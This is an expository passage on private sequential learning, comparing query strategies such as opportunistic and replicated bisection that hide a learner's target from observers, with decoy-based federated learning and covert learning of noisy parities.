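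The diameter of the set, the distance between its lowest and highest members, is one possible measure of privacy, but it can be large even when a competitor has a good chance of guessing correctly. If the set consists of one cent near 15.00 and one cent near 25.00, its diameter is about ten dollars, almost the whole range, yet a competitor who picks one of the two at random is right half the time. Total length can also mislead, because it ignores how far apart the cents are. Eight separate cents spaced 128 cents apart have the same total length as a single stretch of eight cents. A competitor who needs to be within 64 cents always succeeds against the single stretch, but has at best a one-in-eight chance against the scattered cents if all are equally likely.

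The measure that Tsitsiklis and colleagues settled on is the *$\delta$-cover number*, the smallest number of intervals of length $\delta$ that together contain the whole set. It is 8 for the scattered cents, 2 for the pair at opposite ends of the range, and 1 for the single stretch. A strategy has *privacy level* $L$ if the $\delta$-cover number of the information set is at least $L$ for every sequence of queries that the strategy can produce:

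$$C_\delta(\mathcal{I}(\bar q)) \geq L.$$

A privacy level of $L$ also means that no observer can guarantee a better than $1/L$ chance of success against every target that fits the queries. If covering the information set takes eight intervals of length $\delta$, the set contains eight points that are all more than $\delta$ apart. No estimate can be within $\delta/2$ of two of them, so the observer's chances of hitting each of the eight add up to at most 1, and at least one of those chances is at most $1/8$. If seven intervals are enough, the observer can choose one at random and name its midpoint, which succeeds with a probability of at least $1/7$ wherever the target is.

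This promise covers only one inference, the location of the target, and lets the observer learn anything else. *Differential privacy*, the most widely used formal definition, is much more demanding, since it requires that a change in any one input hardly affects the distribution of what the observer sees. It also usually protects people other than the learner. *Learning Privately with Labeled and Unlabeled Examples* (2014), for instance, addresses the risk that a learner's choice of queries depends on individuals' data, so that someone watching a testing site could find out about those individuals. A learner that protects against only one inference can use far fewer queries than a universal guarantee would require.

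### Four ways to find the price

Bisection uses $\log(1/\varepsilon) = 10$ queries (all logarithms here are to base 2), but its privacy level is 1 rather than the desired 8, because a single interval covers the two cents that remain.

At the other extreme, the firm can fix all its test prices in advance and survey every cent from 15.01 to 25.23. The test prices are then the same whatever the best price is, so the competitor learns nothing and the information set is still the entire range. This *dense grid* takes $1/\varepsilon - 1 = 1{,}023$ queries.

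*Replicated bisection* combines the two. The firm first surveys the seven prices that divide the range into eight blocks of 128 cents: 16.28, 17.56, 18.84, 20.12, 21.40, 22.68 and 23.96. It would send these seven queries in any case, so they reveal nothing to the competitor, but the firm learns from the results that its best price is in the third block, between 17.56 and 18.84. The firm then bisects that block, and each time it surveys a price there, it also surveys the price at the same position in the other seven blocks. In the first round it surveys the midpoints of all eight blocks, from lowest to highest. It then uses only the result from the third block to decide whether to go lower or higher in every block.

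After seven rounds the firm has found 18.37. The competitor has watched eight identical searches end at 15.81, 17.09, 18.37, 19.65, 20.93, 22.21, 23.49 and 24.77, and cannot tell which one was real. The firm uses 7 queries for the blocks and 8 in each of the seven rounds, 63 in total. In general, the number of queries is $L\log\frac{1}{L\varepsilon} + L - 1$. Each extra bit of precision takes $L$ queries instead of one, because the firm has to copy every step of the real search.

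Tsitsiklis and colleagues found a strategy that needs fewer queries, *opportunistic bisection*. The firm starts with eight pairs of queries. In each block it tests the lowest price and the price one cent higher: 15.00 and 15.01, 16.28 and 16.29, and so on up to 23.96 and 23.97. Each pair is a guess that the best price lies between its two members. If a guess is right, the firm has found the best price to the cent. Its next step depends on whether one of the guesses was right.

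The guesses are usually all wrong, as they are for 18.37. The firm still learns from the sixteen results that its best price lies between the third and fourth guesses, which are 127 cents apart. It bisects only this gap, and seven queries narrow it to less than one cent.

If one of the guesses is right, the firm needs no more surveys, but if it stopped, the competitor would learn that a guess was right. It therefore picks one of the eight gaps at random and runs a fake bisection there. It surveys the midpoint, ignores the result, tosses a coin to decide whether to move up or down, and repeats this until it has sent seven queries.

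In both cases the competitor sees eight pairs followed by a bisection of one gap. The bisection may have been genuine, with the best price right next to the last query. Or the best price may be in any of the eight guesses, and a random choice of gap and a run of coin tosses happened to produce these seven test prices. The information set includes every price that could have led to these queries, however unlikely, so all eight guesses belong to it. They are 128 cents apart, and an interval of length $\delta$ can contain at most one cent's worth of them, so covering them takes eight intervals. The strategy has privacy level 8 and uses $16 + 7 = 23$ queries, or $2L + \log\frac{1}{L\varepsilon}$ in general.

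The table compares the four strategies for $L = 8$ and $\delta = 1/8$, at the firm's precision and at a precision about a thousand times finer.

| Strategy | Number of queries | $\varepsilon = 1/1{,}024$ | $\varepsilon = 1/1{,}048{,}576$ | Privacy level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | $\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$ | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| Dense grid | $\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1$ | 1,023 | 1,048,575 | 8 |
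| Replicated bisection | $L\log\frac{1}{L\varepsilon} + L - 1$ | 63 | 143 | 8 |
| Opportunistic bisection | $\log\frac{1}{L\varepsilon} + 2L$ | 23 | 33 | 8 |

With opportunistic bisection, the extra precision takes ten more queries, the same as with no privacy. But the strategy depends on the coin tosses, and Tsitsiklis and colleagues didn't know whether a learner without randomness could do about as well.

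### The fewest queries that will do

Opportunistic bisection is close to the best possible under this definition. Write $N^*$ for the smallest number of queries that gives a learner both an error of at most $\varepsilon/2$ and a privacy level of $L$. Tsitsiklis and colleagues proved that whenever $2\varepsilon < \delta \leq 1/L$,

$$\max\left\{\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon},\ \log\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon} + 2L - 4\right\} \leq N^* \leq \log\frac{1}{L\varepsilon} + 2L.$$

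For the firm, the lower bound is $7 + 16 - 4 = 19$ and the upper bound is 23. Both conditions on $\delta$ are mild. An observer who hopes to profit from someone else's surveys will presumably accept a rougher answer than the learner wants, so $\delta$ should be larger than $2\varepsilon$. If $\delta$ were much larger than $1/L$, fewer than $L$ intervals would cover the range, so no strategy could reach privacy level $L$.

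The upper bound is the number of queries that opportunistic bisection uses. The $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ in the lower bound is the number needed for the search itself, since each response at best halves the number of cents where the target could be. The other term takes longer to explain. A learner can't be sure of its answer until two of its queries, at most a cent apart, have the target between them. The competitor can see every such close pair in the record and rule out any price that doesn't lie inside one, so scattering single queries around the range as decoys doesn't hide the target. A false location is only plausible if it has a close pair of its own, which takes two queries.

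Suppose the best price lies in the lowest block, between 15.00 and 16.28. This block contains 128 cents, so for at least one price in it the firm needs seven queries inside the block. Those seven queries may form several close pairs, but they count as one location because a single interval of length $\delta$ covers them all. The other seven locations must come from close pairs elsewhere in the range. That would take fourteen more queries, but one pair may straddle the edge of the block and another may use the top of the range as one of its members, which reduces the number to twelve. The total is therefore nineteen queries.

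By this argument, the queries that find the target and the queries that hide it have to be different ones. The argument is nearly exact when the observer will accept a rough estimate. For an observer who needs a precise one, it misses something, because it places the target in a known interval of length $\delta$ from the start and leaves out the cost of finding that interval. In their 2019 paper, Xu and colleagues included this cost and proved that

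$$\max\left\{\left\lceil\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil + L - 8,\ \left\lceil\log\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil + 2L - 4\right\} \leq N^* \leq \max\left\{\left\lceil\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil + L,\ \left\lceil\log\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil + 2L\right\}.$$

The brackets mean rounding up. The two sides are never more than eight queries apart, however small $\delta$ is.

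For the firm, with $\delta = 1/8$, these bounds are again 19 and 23. But suppose the competitor can only use an estimate that is within two cents of the best price, so that $\delta$ is $4/1024$. Opportunistic bisection still takes 23 queries, because it doesn't depend on $\delta$, whereas the strategy of Xu and colleagues takes 18. The firm now places its guesses where a bisection would have put its queries, instead of spacing them evenly. The first pair is 20.12 and 20.13, the next pair is at 17.56 or 22.68 depending on the result, and so on. Each pair creates a false location and halves the range. After eight pairs only about four cents remain, and two more queries finish the search. If a guess turns out to be right, the firm carries on with coin tosses as before. Guesses placed this way end up only a few cents apart, which confuses an observer who needs to be within two cents but not one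 who only needs to be within 64.

### Guesses that an observer can ignore

Opportunistic bisection gets its privacy from eight guesses, which together cover eight cents of a 1,024-cent range. If the best price is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, it falls inside one of them with probability $L\varepsilon = 8/1024$, or about 0.8%. Otherwise, the firm runs an ordinary bisection in full view, and its last test price is within a cent of the best one. A competitor who always copies the last test price therefore succeeds at least 99.2% of the time, even though the strategy's privacy level of 8 seemed to limit the competitor to a one-in-eight chance.

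Both figures are correct. The privacy level guarantees that, for any record of queries, there is some target fitting the record on which the observer would fail at least seven times out of eight. For a competitor who copies the last test price, the targets that cause these failures are the ones inside the guesses. The competitor usually fails when the best price is inside a guess, which rarely happens.

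The competitor can also see this from a single record, because it knows the strategy. If the best price is next to the last query, the firm was certain to send the seven final queries that the competitor saw. If the best price is inside a guess, the firm had only a 1 in 512 chance of sending them, because it had to pick the right gap out of eight and get the right result on six coin tosses. The guesses stay in the information set only because the definition treats a 1 in 512 chance the same as certainty.

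Greater precision makes the problem worse. At the finer precision in the table, the guesses contain the target less than once in 100,000 times. A coarser search does better, but not by enough. If the firm only needed to narrow its price to a 32-cent band, the eight guesses would cover a quarter of the range, and the competitor would still be right at least three times out of four. Making the guesses wider without lowering the precision wouldn't help, because if the firm found its price inside a wide guess, it would have to keep searching there, and the competitor would see those queries too.

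Tsitsiklis and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They describe the strategy as mathematically valid and optimal in the worst case, but possibly undesirable for a learner who wants a very accurate estimate. They write that an observer who accepts a small risk of error would do much better to follow the bisection and ignore the guesses. One remedy they propose is to restrict the information set to targets that would have produced the observed queries with a probability above some level $\xi$, rather than above zero. In the pricing example, setting $\xi$ to $1/512$ or higher removes all eight guesses and leaves only the two cents or so around the last query. They leave open whether some version of opportunistic bisection could satisfy the stricter definition.

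The original definition gives the learner only a weak guarantee, because the worst case it considers is the observer's, whereas a worst-case guarantee in statistics is normally the strongest kind. In their 2021 paper, Xu and colleagues called a closely related criterion "arguably the weakest privacy guarantee", since a learner can satisfy it even if the observer finds the target in the great majority of cases. The definition does suit some observers, though. Xu and colleagues think their criterion is appropriate when the observer has to be right whatever the truth turns out to be, like a prosecutor who must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and can't rely on assumptions about how likely the innocent explanations are. A few far-fetched alternatives may be all the learner needs against such an observer.

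A competitor choosing its own price is under no such obligation. Xu describes the observer in the worst-case model as more risk-averse than one who only has to do well on average, and a rival firm would surely accept an estimate that is right 99 times in 100. So 23 surveys don't give the firm in the example the privacy it wants. Tsitsiklis and colleagues' other remedy is to treat the target as random and limit the observer's average chance of success. By that standard, opportunistic bisection offers the firm almost no protection. Replicated bisection still limits the competitor to a one-in-eight chance, but it requires 40 more surveys.

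## Hiding the result when answers are noisy or the search has many dimensions

A competitor who copies the firm's last test price nearly always defeats opportunistic bisection. To count this as a failure of privacy, the *Bayesian* formulation treats the target $v^*$ as random, in the simplest case equally likely to be anywhere in the range. It then requires that every estimate $\tilde v$ the observer could compute from the queries satisfies

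$$\Pr\left[\,|\tilde v - v^*| \leq \frac{\delta}{2}\,\right] \leq \frac{1}{L}.$$

The probability covers both the random target and the learner's own coin tosses.

### Why privacy now multiplies the number of queries

An observer who only has to be right often enough can pick one of the learner's queries at random as the estimate. When the best price is 18.37, at least seven of the 23 queries in opportunistic bisection lie within 64 cents of it, so this method succeeds at least 30% of the time. To reduce that to one in eight, the firm would have to combine the seven queries with 49 outside that range, for a total of 56.

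The worst-case definition only required a false location to be possible, which the learner could achieve with one pair of queries. The Bayesian definition requires it to be as likely as the real one, so the learner must also run a full search at each false location. Each extra query near the target therefore requires $L-1$ more elsewhere.

Xu proved an early version of this result, and in their 2019 paper Xu and colleagues tightened it to

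$$\left\lfloor\log\frac{1}{L\delta}\right\rfloor + L\left(\log\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}-2\right)-1 \;\leq\; N^* \;\leq\; \left\lfloor\log\frac{1}{L\delta}\right\rfloor + L\left(\left\lceil\log\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil+2\right)-1,$$

for $2\varepsilon \leq \delta \leq 1/L$. The first term counts the queries that narrow the range to an interval of length $L\delta$. The learner can send these openly, because an observer who knows only that interval still has at best a one-in-$L$ chance. The second term is the rest of the search, repeated $L$ times. For the firm, with $L=8$ and a competitor who can use an estimate within 64 cents, the bounds are 39 and 71. Replicated bisection, at 63 queries, is already in that range.

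The open phase starts to save queries when the competitor needs more precision, for example to within two cents. The firm bisects openly five times, which leaves the 32 cents from 18.20 to 18.52. It uses seven queries to divide these into eight blocks of four cents, then runs the same two-step search in all eight at once. The competitor sees searches end at 18.21, 18.25 and so on up to 18.49, and has no reason to prefer 18.37. The total is $5+7+16=28$ queries.

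| Firm's precision | Competitor must be within | No privacy | Worst-case definition | Bayesian definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cent | 64 cents | 10 | 23 | 63 |
| One cent | 2 cents | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| About a thousandth of a cent | 64 cents | 20 | 33 | 143 |

The numbers are for $L=8$ and the best strategy described so far. $L$ multiplies only the part of the search that is finer than the observer's tolerance. If the observer needs nearly the same precision as the learner, that part is short, and privacy adds a constant multiple of $L$ to the total.

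The learner also hides at different times under the two definitions. In the worst-case setting, it plants its false locations early, while it is still searching broadly. In the Bayesian setting, it searches openly first and hides at the end. An observer can exploit this by ignoring the early queries and picking at random among the later ones. Xu and colleagues used such an observer to prove their lower bound.

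### When a response can be wrong

A survey of a few hundred customers can give the wrong answer. Suppose each response is correct with probability $p$, between one half and one. Ordinary bisection then fails, because a single wrong response makes it discard the half of the range that contains the target. Search methods built for noise keep a running estimate of how likely each location is to be the target and return to the likely ones, so an observer can see their queries cluster around the target too.

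A search with noisy answers is harder to hide than a bisection. The strategies above all depend on the learner knowing for certain, after a few queries, which small block holds the target. With noise, the learner is never certain, and even queries far from the target slightly change the observer's odds. Xu and colleagues designed a strategy whose queries, given certain other information, are statistically independent of the target's exact position within a small neighbourhood. This independence let them bound how much the queries leak.

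No finite number of noisy responses gives certainty, so they considered two standards of accuracy. If the learner's error only has to be at most $\varepsilon/2$ on average, the number of queries is

$$N_{\text{avg}} \approx L\log\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

If the error has to be that small with probability at least $1-1/M$, it is

$$N_{\text{whp}} \approx L\log\frac{M\delta}{\varepsilon}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

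Here $\approx$ means up to constant factors that depend only on $p$. As in the noiseless case, $L$ multiplies only the fine part of the search. The second formula has an extra $L\log M$ because the learner needs about $\log M$ queries near the target to be that confident, and must copy each one $L$ times. The constants grow like $1/(p-\frac12)^2$ as the responses approach coin tosses, so surveys that are right 55% of the time need about four times as many queries as surveys that are right 60% of the time.

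These formulas describe how the number of queries grows, but they are of little use for budgeting. If surveys are right 90% of the time and accuracy is required only on average, the exact theorem bounds the firm's number of queries between 23 and about 8,000. Privacy is only part of the difficulty, since the best constant for ordinary noisy search is also an open problem.

### From yes-or-no responses to gradients

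Many learners receive more than a direction from each query. In federated learning, the learner submits a set of parameters and receives a *gradient*, the slope of the error in every direction. It wants the parameters where the error is lowest. Xu and colleagues studied the one-dimensional version in their 2021 paper. The unknown function is *convex* (it curves upwards throughout), each query returns its exact slope at one point, and the target is the minimizer, the point where the function is lowest. The firm's problem has this form if its revenue curve bends downwards throughout, because turning the curve upside down makes it convex. The search for the smallest effective dose of a drug also has this form. Xu and colleagues imagine a rival company enrolling someone in the trial to see which doses are tested.

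A slope measured far away can give the minimizer away if the function has a simple known form, as with the quadratic revenue curve. The 2021 paper rules this out with a richness condition. Take any function in the class and any interval around its minimizer. For every point in the interval, the class must contain another function that has its minimizer there and the same slopes everywhere outside. All convex functions together satisfy this condition, and so do the piecewise linear ones. From outside the interval, the learner then finds out only on which side the minimizer lies, and the worst-case bounds look much as they did for yes-or-no responses:

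$$2L+\log\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}-2 \;\leq\; N^* \;\leq\; \begin{cases} 2L+\log\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon} & \text{if } L\geq\log\frac{1}{\delta},\\[2pt] L+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For the firm and a competitor who needs to be within two cents, this is 16 to 18 queries. The strategy again sends pairs of queries as guesses and places them by bisection, but after a correct guess it always moves upwards instead of tossing coins. The competitor sees the same test prices whether the best price lies in the cent starting at 20.12, 22.68, 23.96, 24.60, 24.92, 25.08, 25.16 or 25.20.

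That satisfies the definition, which requires only that no estimate be reliable for every function in the class. But it doesn't protect a firm whose best price is 18.37. The second guess is at 17.56, and the competitor can rule out 20.12 because the firm would have moved up after a correct first guess. Every later move downwards rules out all the guesses before it, and by the end all eight have been ruled out. The coin tosses in the earlier strategies at least kept the false locations possible for every target.

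For the Bayesian version, the learner and the observer need a shared prior over whole functions. Xu and colleagues used a *Dirichlet process*, a standard way to generate random increasing curves, for the slope. A parameter $\alpha$ sets its character: when $\alpha$ is small, the slope rises in a few large jumps and the function consists of a few straight pieces, and when $\alpha$ is large, the function is close to a smooth quadratic. They proved that

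$$c_1 L\log\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon} \;\leq\; N^* \;\leq\; L\log\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}+c_2L+\log\frac{1}{\delta L},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend only on $\alpha$. The theorem applies only to an observer who needs a fairly precise estimate, and the limit on $\delta$ gets tighter as $\alpha$ grows. With $L=8$, $\delta$ has to be below $1/224$ even when $\alpha$ is close to zero, so the theorem never covers the competitor who can use an estimate within 64 cents. It covers the one who needs to be within two cents only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.5.

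Some locations are more likely than others to contain the minimizer, and the observer knows which, so copying each move of the real search into other blocks doesn't work here. The learner instead picks $L$ intervals that are equally likely to contain the minimizer and at least $\delta$ apart. In each interval that doesn't contain the true minimizer, the learner draws a false one from the prior and searches for that.

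With full gradients, the number of queries is therefore still multiplied by $L$, though the constant may be smaller. The two bounds agree to leading order only as $\alpha$ approaches zero, where a slope gives the learner hardly more information than a direction. For smoother functions $c_1$ can be smaller than 1, but it is not known whether a learner could actually use fewer queries in that case.

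### More than one dimension

Suppose the firm has three products to price and can ask of each one separately whether its best price is above some value. In their 2019 paper, Xu and colleagues counted the observer as successful only if it is within $\delta/2$ on every coordinate. With $d$ coordinates, the learner then needs only privacy level $K=L^{1/d}$ on each of them, and the Bayesian query complexity per coordinate is roughly

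$$\frac{N_d}{d} \approx K\log\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}+\log\frac{1}{K\delta}.$$

With three products, two equally plausible prices for each already give $2^3=8$ combinations. Against a competitor with a 64-cent tolerance, the firm needs 17 queries per product, or 51 in total, compared with 30 without privacy. Hiding all three prices takes fewer queries than the 63 it took to hide one.

This saving comes from the definition, which still gives the competitor an even chance of getting any single price right. With a thousand coordinates, a learner could run double searches on three, leave the other 997 exposed, and still have privacy level 8. Xu and colleagues justify the definition by saying that one coordinate of a model often has little predictive power alone. That is a fair reason not to protect every coordinate separately, but an observer who has nearly all the coordinates probably has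 a useful model.

The lower bound also assumes that the learner searches each coordinate independently. If the learner can ask about combinations, such as whether a weighted sum of the coordinates exceeds some value, the known lower bound is much weaker. Xu and colleagues conjecture that such questions don't help.

For convex functions, Xu and colleagues extended the worst-case result only to *separable* functions, which are sums of one function per coordinate. Setting prices for umbrellas and notebooks may be a separable problem, but setting them for coffee machines and their capsules is not, because the best price for one depends on the price of the other. The general convex case is open, and a result for training neural networks would have to go beyond it, since a network's error is usually neither separable nor convex.

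### Noisy gradients and a definition that needed repair

*Optimal Query Complexity of Secure Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Tang, Ho and Liu, 2021) studies the minimization of a convex function when each response gives the function's value and gradient with random errors added. The learner must come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum with high probability, while an observer who sees the queries must have probability at most $1/L$ of coming within its own tolerance of the optimum.

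The number of queries depends on how sharply the function rises around its minimizer. If it rises at least in proportion to the distance raised to the power $\kappa$, the number is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{L}{\varepsilon^{(2\kappa-2)/\kappa}} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{L}{\varepsilon^{2\kappa-2}}.$$

The first expression applies when $\varepsilon$ limits the error in the function's value, and the second when it limits the distance from the minimizer. Removing the factor $L$ from each gives the classic rates for optimization without privacy. For a function that rises like a parabola ($\kappa=2$), finding the minimizer twice as precisely takes four times as many queries.

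That is far more than in the noisy search above, where doubling the precision added a fixed number of queries. The earlier model assumes that a response is equally likely to be right however close the query is to the target. But near the bottom of a parabola, the slope approaches zero and random errors hide it. The firm's surveys are probably more like this, because revenue hardly changes around the best price, so the logarithmic formulas are likely to underestimate the number of queries it needs.

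The learner's protocol resembles replicated bisection but can use any efficient optimization method instead of bisection. The total number of queries depends only logarithmically on the observer's tolerance.

The original definition of security, published in 2020, required the limit of $1/L$ to hold for every observer and every function. Xu and colleagues pointed out that no strategy can meet this requirement. A competitor who always guesses 18.37, without looking at any queries, is certain to be right when the best price is 18.37. Tang and colleagues accepted the point and restricted the definition to "reasonable" observers, who fix their method in advance, initially consider every location equally likely, and hold beliefs that average out to that starting point. This makes their definition close to Bayesian security. They state the lower bound for any number of dimensions but don't analyse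 how the query complexity depends on that number.

### Choosing at each step whether to learn

There are no such theorems for neural networks, only experiments. Jain and Krishnamurthy (2023), in *Controlling Federated Learning for Covertness*, considered a server that trains a model over a fixed number of rounds while one of the participating devices belongs to an eavesdropper. In each round the server broadcasts either its real parameters or a decoy. The decoys come from a second, parallel training run, so they also look like a gradually improving model.

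When few devices take part in a round, the gradient is noisy and the server may discard it. The server therefore has to choose which rounds to learn in and which to use for decoys. Jain and Krishnamurthy formulate this as a *Markov decision process*, a standard model for making a series of choices under changing conditions. The state is the number of devices currently taking part and the number of successful updates still needed. The server is penalized for revealing a real query and for finishing with updates missing. Under their assumptions, the best policy is to learn when the number of updates still needed is above a threshold and to send a decoy otherwise. In their simulations, the threshold was lower when more devices took part. The server thus does more of its learning early and in rounds with many devices, and sends more decoys when the model is nearly finished.

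They tested this on a classifier for toxic comments. An eavesdropper who obtained the classifier could use it to train a generator of hate speech that the classifier misses. The experiment used 20 simulated devices, each with 5,443 training comments, and ran for 45 rounds. The number of successful updates required is 16 in the main text and 20 in the appendix, but either way most rounds could be decoys. They compared their method with a "greedy" server, which sends real queries until it has all its updates and then sends decoys.

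| Server's policy | Eavesdropper's data | Eavesdropper's accuracy | Server's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | None | 83% | 84% |
| Threshold | None | 52% | 81% |
| Greedy | Small public set, 10% toxic | 83% | 82% |
| Threshold | Small public set, 10% toxic | 69% | 81% |

Half of the test comments were toxic, so 52% accuracy is barely better than chance. Hiding the result lowered the server's accuracy by between one and three percentage points.

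The follow-up *Structured Reinforcement Learning for Incentivized Stochastic Covert Optimization* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2024) lets the server also pay devices to contribute more data. With 35 devices and 100 rounds, the server reached 90% and the eavesdropper 54%, compared with 89% for the eavesdropper under the greedy policy. When the server chose its queries and payments at random, the eavesdropper reached 53%, but the server reached only 52%.

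These results depend heavily on how the eavesdropper chooses between the two training runs. In both experiments it can tell the runs apart and trusts the one with more queries (in the follow-up, the one with more money spent on it), so the server only has to keep the decoys in the majority. An eavesdropper who knew this would choose the other run and get the real model. The theoretical work assumes throughout that the observer knows the learner's strategy. Under that assumption, two runs could never give a privacy level above 2, because a random guess between them is right half the time. Jain and Krishnamurthy mention that a server could use several decoy runs, but they tested only one.

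### An observer with data of its own

An eavesdropper who has some labelled comments can test both models on them and keep the better one. In the second half of the table, the server counters this by training the decoy on that same public data set. The decoy then does well on the eavesdropper's test but poorly on toxic comments in general, because it was trained on so few of them. This requires the server to know what data the eavesdropper holds, which Jain and Krishnamurthy list as a limitation of their method.

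Further experiments used images of handwritten digits, 20 devices, and 30 successful updates in 120 rounds. The eavesdropper had between 10% and 100% as much data as one device, and most of it could be concentrated on two of the ten digits. The table gives the eavesdropper's accuracy when the server hides the result.

| Eavesdropper's data, relative to one device | 99% from two digits | 90% from two digits | All digits equally | Server doesn't hide |
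|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 73% | 93% | 86% |
| 40% | 45% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 100% | 63% | 92% | 97% | 85% |

Hiding works well against an eavesdropper who has seen almost nothing but two digits. With balanced data, the eavesdropper does better than if the server had hidden nothing, probably because a decoy trained on balanced data is itself a good model, and the server broadcasts it. Even with 90% of the data from two digits, hiding fails once the eavesdropper has 40% as much data as a single device. Decoys of this kind therefore protect a model only from someone who couldn't have trained a decent one alone. Digits are easy to learn from few examples, so in harder tasks the eavesdropper may need more data before hiding fails.

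There appears to be no newer experiment in which a learner chooses between real queries and decoys. The closest work, Maity and Chakrabarti's *On Model Protection in Federated Learning against Eavesdropping Attacks* (2025), studies a different leak, in which an eavesdropper intercepts what one device sends to the server. It measures protection by the expected squared distance between the device's model and the eavesdropper's estimate of it. Many common algorithms have each device upload its whole model, which gives no protection. Uploading only the change the device made to the server's model gives some protection, even if the eavesdropper intercepts every message, because the eavesdropper doesn't see how the other devices changed the server's model in between. Tests on a standard set of small photographs supported this. Uploading only the change wouldn't stop the eavesdroppers in Jain and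 Krishnamurthy's experiments, who take part in the training and receive the server's model directly.

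## Covert learning against an observer who sees questions and answers

Decoys don't work against an observer who sees the responses as well as the queries. A competitor watching replicated bisection could use the survey results to tell which of the eight searches was real. A laboratory that runs a drug company's assays is such an observer, since it produces the results itself. Canetti and Karchmer wanted to hide the target even from observers like this. Every existing algorithm they knew of for learning with membership queries let anyone who read the transcript learn the function too.

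They solve this by limiting the observer's computing power, which the work on private sequential learning left unlimited. The observer can run only efficient algorithms, meaning ones whose running time is polynomial in the size of the problem. The learner then tries to produce a transcript that it can decipher but an efficient observer can't.

### What the observer is allowed to learn

The transcript always reveals something to the observer, because every response in it is a fact about the target. Even a learner who picked its queries at random would give the observer a set of random examples. Canetti and Karchmer therefore define *covert learning* to require that an efficient observer learn no more from the transcript than it would from some random examples.

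They make this precise with a *simulator*, a standard device in cryptography. The simulator is an efficient program that receives random examples of the target and the number of queries the learner will send. It can't query the target and isn't told which hypothesis class the learner has chosen. From these inputs it produces a fake transcript. If no efficient observer can tell the fake from the real one, then anything the observer could work out from the real transcript could also be worked out from the fake, and therefore from random examples alone.

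A covert learning algorithm has to meet two conditions. *Completeness* is the usual promise of agnostic learning, slightly generalised. For every hypothesis class $H$ in an agreed collection, the learner's output $h$ satisfies

$$\Pr\left[\mathrm{error}(h) \leq \alpha \cdot \min_{g \in H}\mathrm{error}(g) + \varepsilon\right] \geq 1-\delta.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary standard, and a larger $\alpha$ lets the learner do worse by that factor. *Privacy* means that a simulator exists for which

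$$\{\text{real transcript}\} \overset{c}{\approx} \{\text{simulated transcript}\}.$$

The symbol stands for computational indistinguishability, meaning that every efficient test has almost the same probability of returning a given result on either one, and the difference between the two probabilities shrinks faster than one over any polynomial.

In this definition, the observer chooses the target, the hypothesis class and the accuracy before the transcript is produced, and it still must not be able to distinguish the real transcript from the simulated one. The privacy therefore doesn't depend on the observer's ignorance of those choices. A rival with a good hunch about the drug company's findings can't use the transcript to confirm it any better than random examples would allow. The guarantee doesn't cover anything that can be inferred from the number of queries, because the simulator receives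 that number.

For many targets, satisfying the definition gives the learner no useful protection. In the bank example, a learner could satisfy the privacy condition perfectly by querying 532 random applicants, but the observer would learn the rule from the same data. The pricing firm isn't protected either, since the results of a few thousand random test prices reveal the best price to the cent. Covert learning is useful only for targets that are easy to learn with membership queries but that no efficient algorithm can learn from random examples.

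### Parities with noise

The standard example of such a gap is the *parity function*, which adds up some of the input's bits and returns 0 if the total is even and 1 if it is odd. Suppose a molecule has four features and is active when exactly one of features 1 and 3 is present. The target is then the string $k = 1010$, and the response to an input $x$ is

$$\langle k,x\rangle = k_1x_1 \oplus k_2x_2 \oplus k_3x_3 \oplus k_4x_4,$$

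where $\oplus$ means addition with $1 \oplus 1 = 0$. Real molecules are unlikely to behave like this, but parities are the simplest targets with the right kind of difficulty.

Parities are easy to learn from random examples if every label is correct. Each example is a linear equation in the bits of $k$, and slightly more than $n$ of them usually determine all $n$ bits. In *learning parity with noise* (LPN), each label is wrong with some probability $\mu$. Solving the equations then fails, because it requires adding many of them together, and a sum of many slightly unreliable equations is almost as likely to be wrong as right.

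Cryptographers write the problem with a random bit matrix $A$ with one row per example, a secret string $s$, and a string $e$ that has a 1 wherever a label is wrong. The solver receives $A$ and $As \oplus e$. In the *search* version it must find $s$. In the *decision* version it only has to tell $As \oplus e$ from uniformly random bits. An efficient algorithm for either version yields one for the other. The LPN assumption is that neither version has an efficient algorithm.

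Canetti and Karchmer's parity algorithm uses the low-noise version, which Alekhnovich proposed in 2003, with $\mu = 1/\sqrt{n}$. A solver can attack it by picking $n$ examples and hoping that all their labels are correct, which happens with probability about $e^{-\sqrt{n}}$. This takes about $10^{14}$ attempts for 1,000 features, which is within reach of a large computing cluster, and more than $10^{43}$ for 10,000. The number of features therefore works like a key length, and a learner with only a few dozen features can't hide anything this way.

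Membership queries remove the difficulty. To find out whether feature 3 matters, the learner queries the input 0010, which has only that feature. It repeats the query a few times and takes the majority response, in case some responses are wrong. Doing this for every feature gives the learner all of $k$, but the observer sees the same queries and responses, so it learns $k$ too.

### Masking a query

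Canetti and Karchmer's learner asks the same questions under a disguise. It first sends $n$ random inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and receives the responses $y_1,\dots,y_n$. It then privately picks a sparse string $s$, in which each bit is 1 with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$, and adds up the random inputs that $s$ selects. If $X$ is the matrix with the random inputs as its columns, this sum is $Xs$. The learner flips a few bits of the sum by adding a second sparse string $e$, and finally adds the query $q$ that it really wants to ask:

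$$\hat q = Xs \oplus e \oplus q.$$

The observer sees $X$ and $\hat q$, but not $s$ or $e$. The vector $Xs \oplus e$ is a list of $n$ LPN labels, with the rows of $X$ as the inputs and $s$ as the secret parity. LPN with a sparse secret is known to be as hard as with a uniformly random one. If LPN is hard, the labels look like coin tosses to the observer, so adding them to $q$ as a one-time pad gives a result that also looks like coin tosses.

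Parities are linear, so the response to a sum of inputs is the sum of their responses. The learner can therefore undo the disguise by adding the responses $y_i$ that $s$ selects to the response to $\hat q$.

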